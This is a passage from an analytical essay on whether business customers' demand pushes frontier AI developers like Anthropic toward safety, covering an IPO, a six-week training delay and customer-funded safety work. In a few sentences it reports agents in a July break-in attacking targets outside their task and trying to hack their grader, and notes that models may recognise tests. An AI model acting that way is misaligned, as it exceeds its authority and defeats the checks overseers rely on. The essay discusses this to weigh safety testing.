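Anthropic's legal structure gives it some protection from shareholders who might object to a costly pause. Anthropic explains in its prospectus that it is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI, and that its founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. But founders also care about revenue, since it funds everything else they want to do. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would still hold after the company missed a revenue target.

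### The six-week delay

A month later, Anthropic did slow down at least a little on its own. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to work such as alignment.

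The announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company was prepared to extend the delay. Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

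There is no public sign that a customer demanded any of this. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei writes that the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". A customer could have asked for the delay privately, but banks mostly ask about models they use or might soon buy, and Anthropic had not begun to train this one.

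Customers also play only a small part in Amodei's latest account of the race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that "sometimes there is also a similar dynamic for customers, or for media."

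This is plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and can judge safety work better than a bank's procurement team can. If Amodei is right, competition for staff does more than competition for customers to spread safety work that customers can't see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects some candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of its importance. Staff also can't remove the commercial pressure. The State of AI describes Coxon, an employee who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and later told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving.

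Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The transfer of staff counts against this, since a company that only wanted good publicity would probably have kept its best engineers where they were. Customers have lost nothing so far, because the delay doesn't affect any model already on sale. Their patience will matter in 2027 if a rival releases a new model first.

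OpenAI had paused its own training earlier in the year, after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". He later said that developers might have to pace their progress to give society time to adapt. He seems to have been persuaded by an alarming incident after ordinary commercial pressure had failed to persuade him.

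Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted them to be predictable, verifiable and common to all the leading developers, and said that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

Customers can't organise coordination between developers. Amodei says that some useful forms of it are legally difficult and will need government support, and he proposes legislation in his November essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race for market share invites the worst outcomes, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when Amodei's own company is ahead. Despite this disagreement, both rely on rules that would bind a developer even if its customers were happy.

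### Safety work that serves both purposes

A defender of business demand could accept all of this and still argue that some of the safety work customers pay for should make catastrophes less likely, even if no customer thinks about them.

The bank's demand for data security, for example, only partly protects a model's weights from theft. To keep the bank's data safe, a developer has to keep out hackers and limit what its own employees can reach. The same precautions make it harder to steal the weights, which a thief could use to run the model without its safeguards. But weights are very large, so a strict limit on how much data can leave a server protects them well. That limit does little to protect a list of the bank's account numbers, which would fit in one email, so a developer that worked only on what its customers feared might never set it.

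Customers also benefit when a developer detects cyberattacks, because banks and hospitals are common targets. A system that recognises stolen logins or an attack in progress protects a bank and could also stop a much larger attack on a power grid.

Tests for agents that exceed their authority may be the most valuable overlap between what business customers want and what reduces catastrophic risk. The agents in the July break-in attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. A bank can test for a milder version of this by asking its agent to handle a refund it isn't allowed to approve and checking whether it looks for a way around the limit. Once a developer has built such tests for customers, it can also use them on its internal agents, though they will work less well on a model that recognises it is being tested.

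Revenue from businesses also funds research that no customer asks for. Amodei argues that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong, whereas researchers could learn little about such dangers from the weaker models of 2023. Building and studying today's models takes a lot of money. If a developer publishes what it learns, its competitors can use the results too.

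How much this work lowers the risk depends on what the developer would have done without it. In the earlier example, suppose customers pay for $1 billion of work that prevents disasters as effectively as the developer's own spending would. A purely selfish developer would then cut its own spending from $1.6 billion to $600 million, and the chance of disaster would remain 0.2%. Customers would have to pay for more than $1.6 billion of work before the risk fell. If they paid for $3 billion, it would fall to 0.05%. A developer whose leaders feared a catastrophe probably wouldn't cut its own spending like this, so the customers' money would reduce the risk more.

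### The same revenue builds stronger models

Business revenue also pays for the capabilities that make a catastrophe possible. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion. It had used so little of the investors' money that customers must have covered most of its spending, including the cost of making Claude more capable.

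Amodei acknowledges that a developer can pull others toward better practices more strongly when it is in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz is more critical, arguing that Anthropic's strategy pushes its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as to adopt better safety practices. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the racing, because he considers even Anthropic's own practices far from adequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

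Suppose a developer completes two important safety projects a year and is five years away from a model that could cause a catastrophe. It will finish ten projects before the model arrives. If business revenue doubles its pace to four a year but also brings the model forward to two and a half years from now, it will still finish only ten. The revenue helps if it brings the model forward by less, for example to four years from now, because the developer will then finish sixteen.

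It is hard to say which case is closer to the truth. Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks and informing the public about them. He also says AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, and that preventing the risks now requires more time. That sounds more like the first case, at least for the past few months.

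An AI company can directly improve the balance between safety and capabilities by moving 100 engineers from capabilities to alignment, or by delaying its next model while safety research continues. A bank that pays for more use of Claude can't control that balance, because its payment funds both kinds of work and Anthropic decides how to divide the money.
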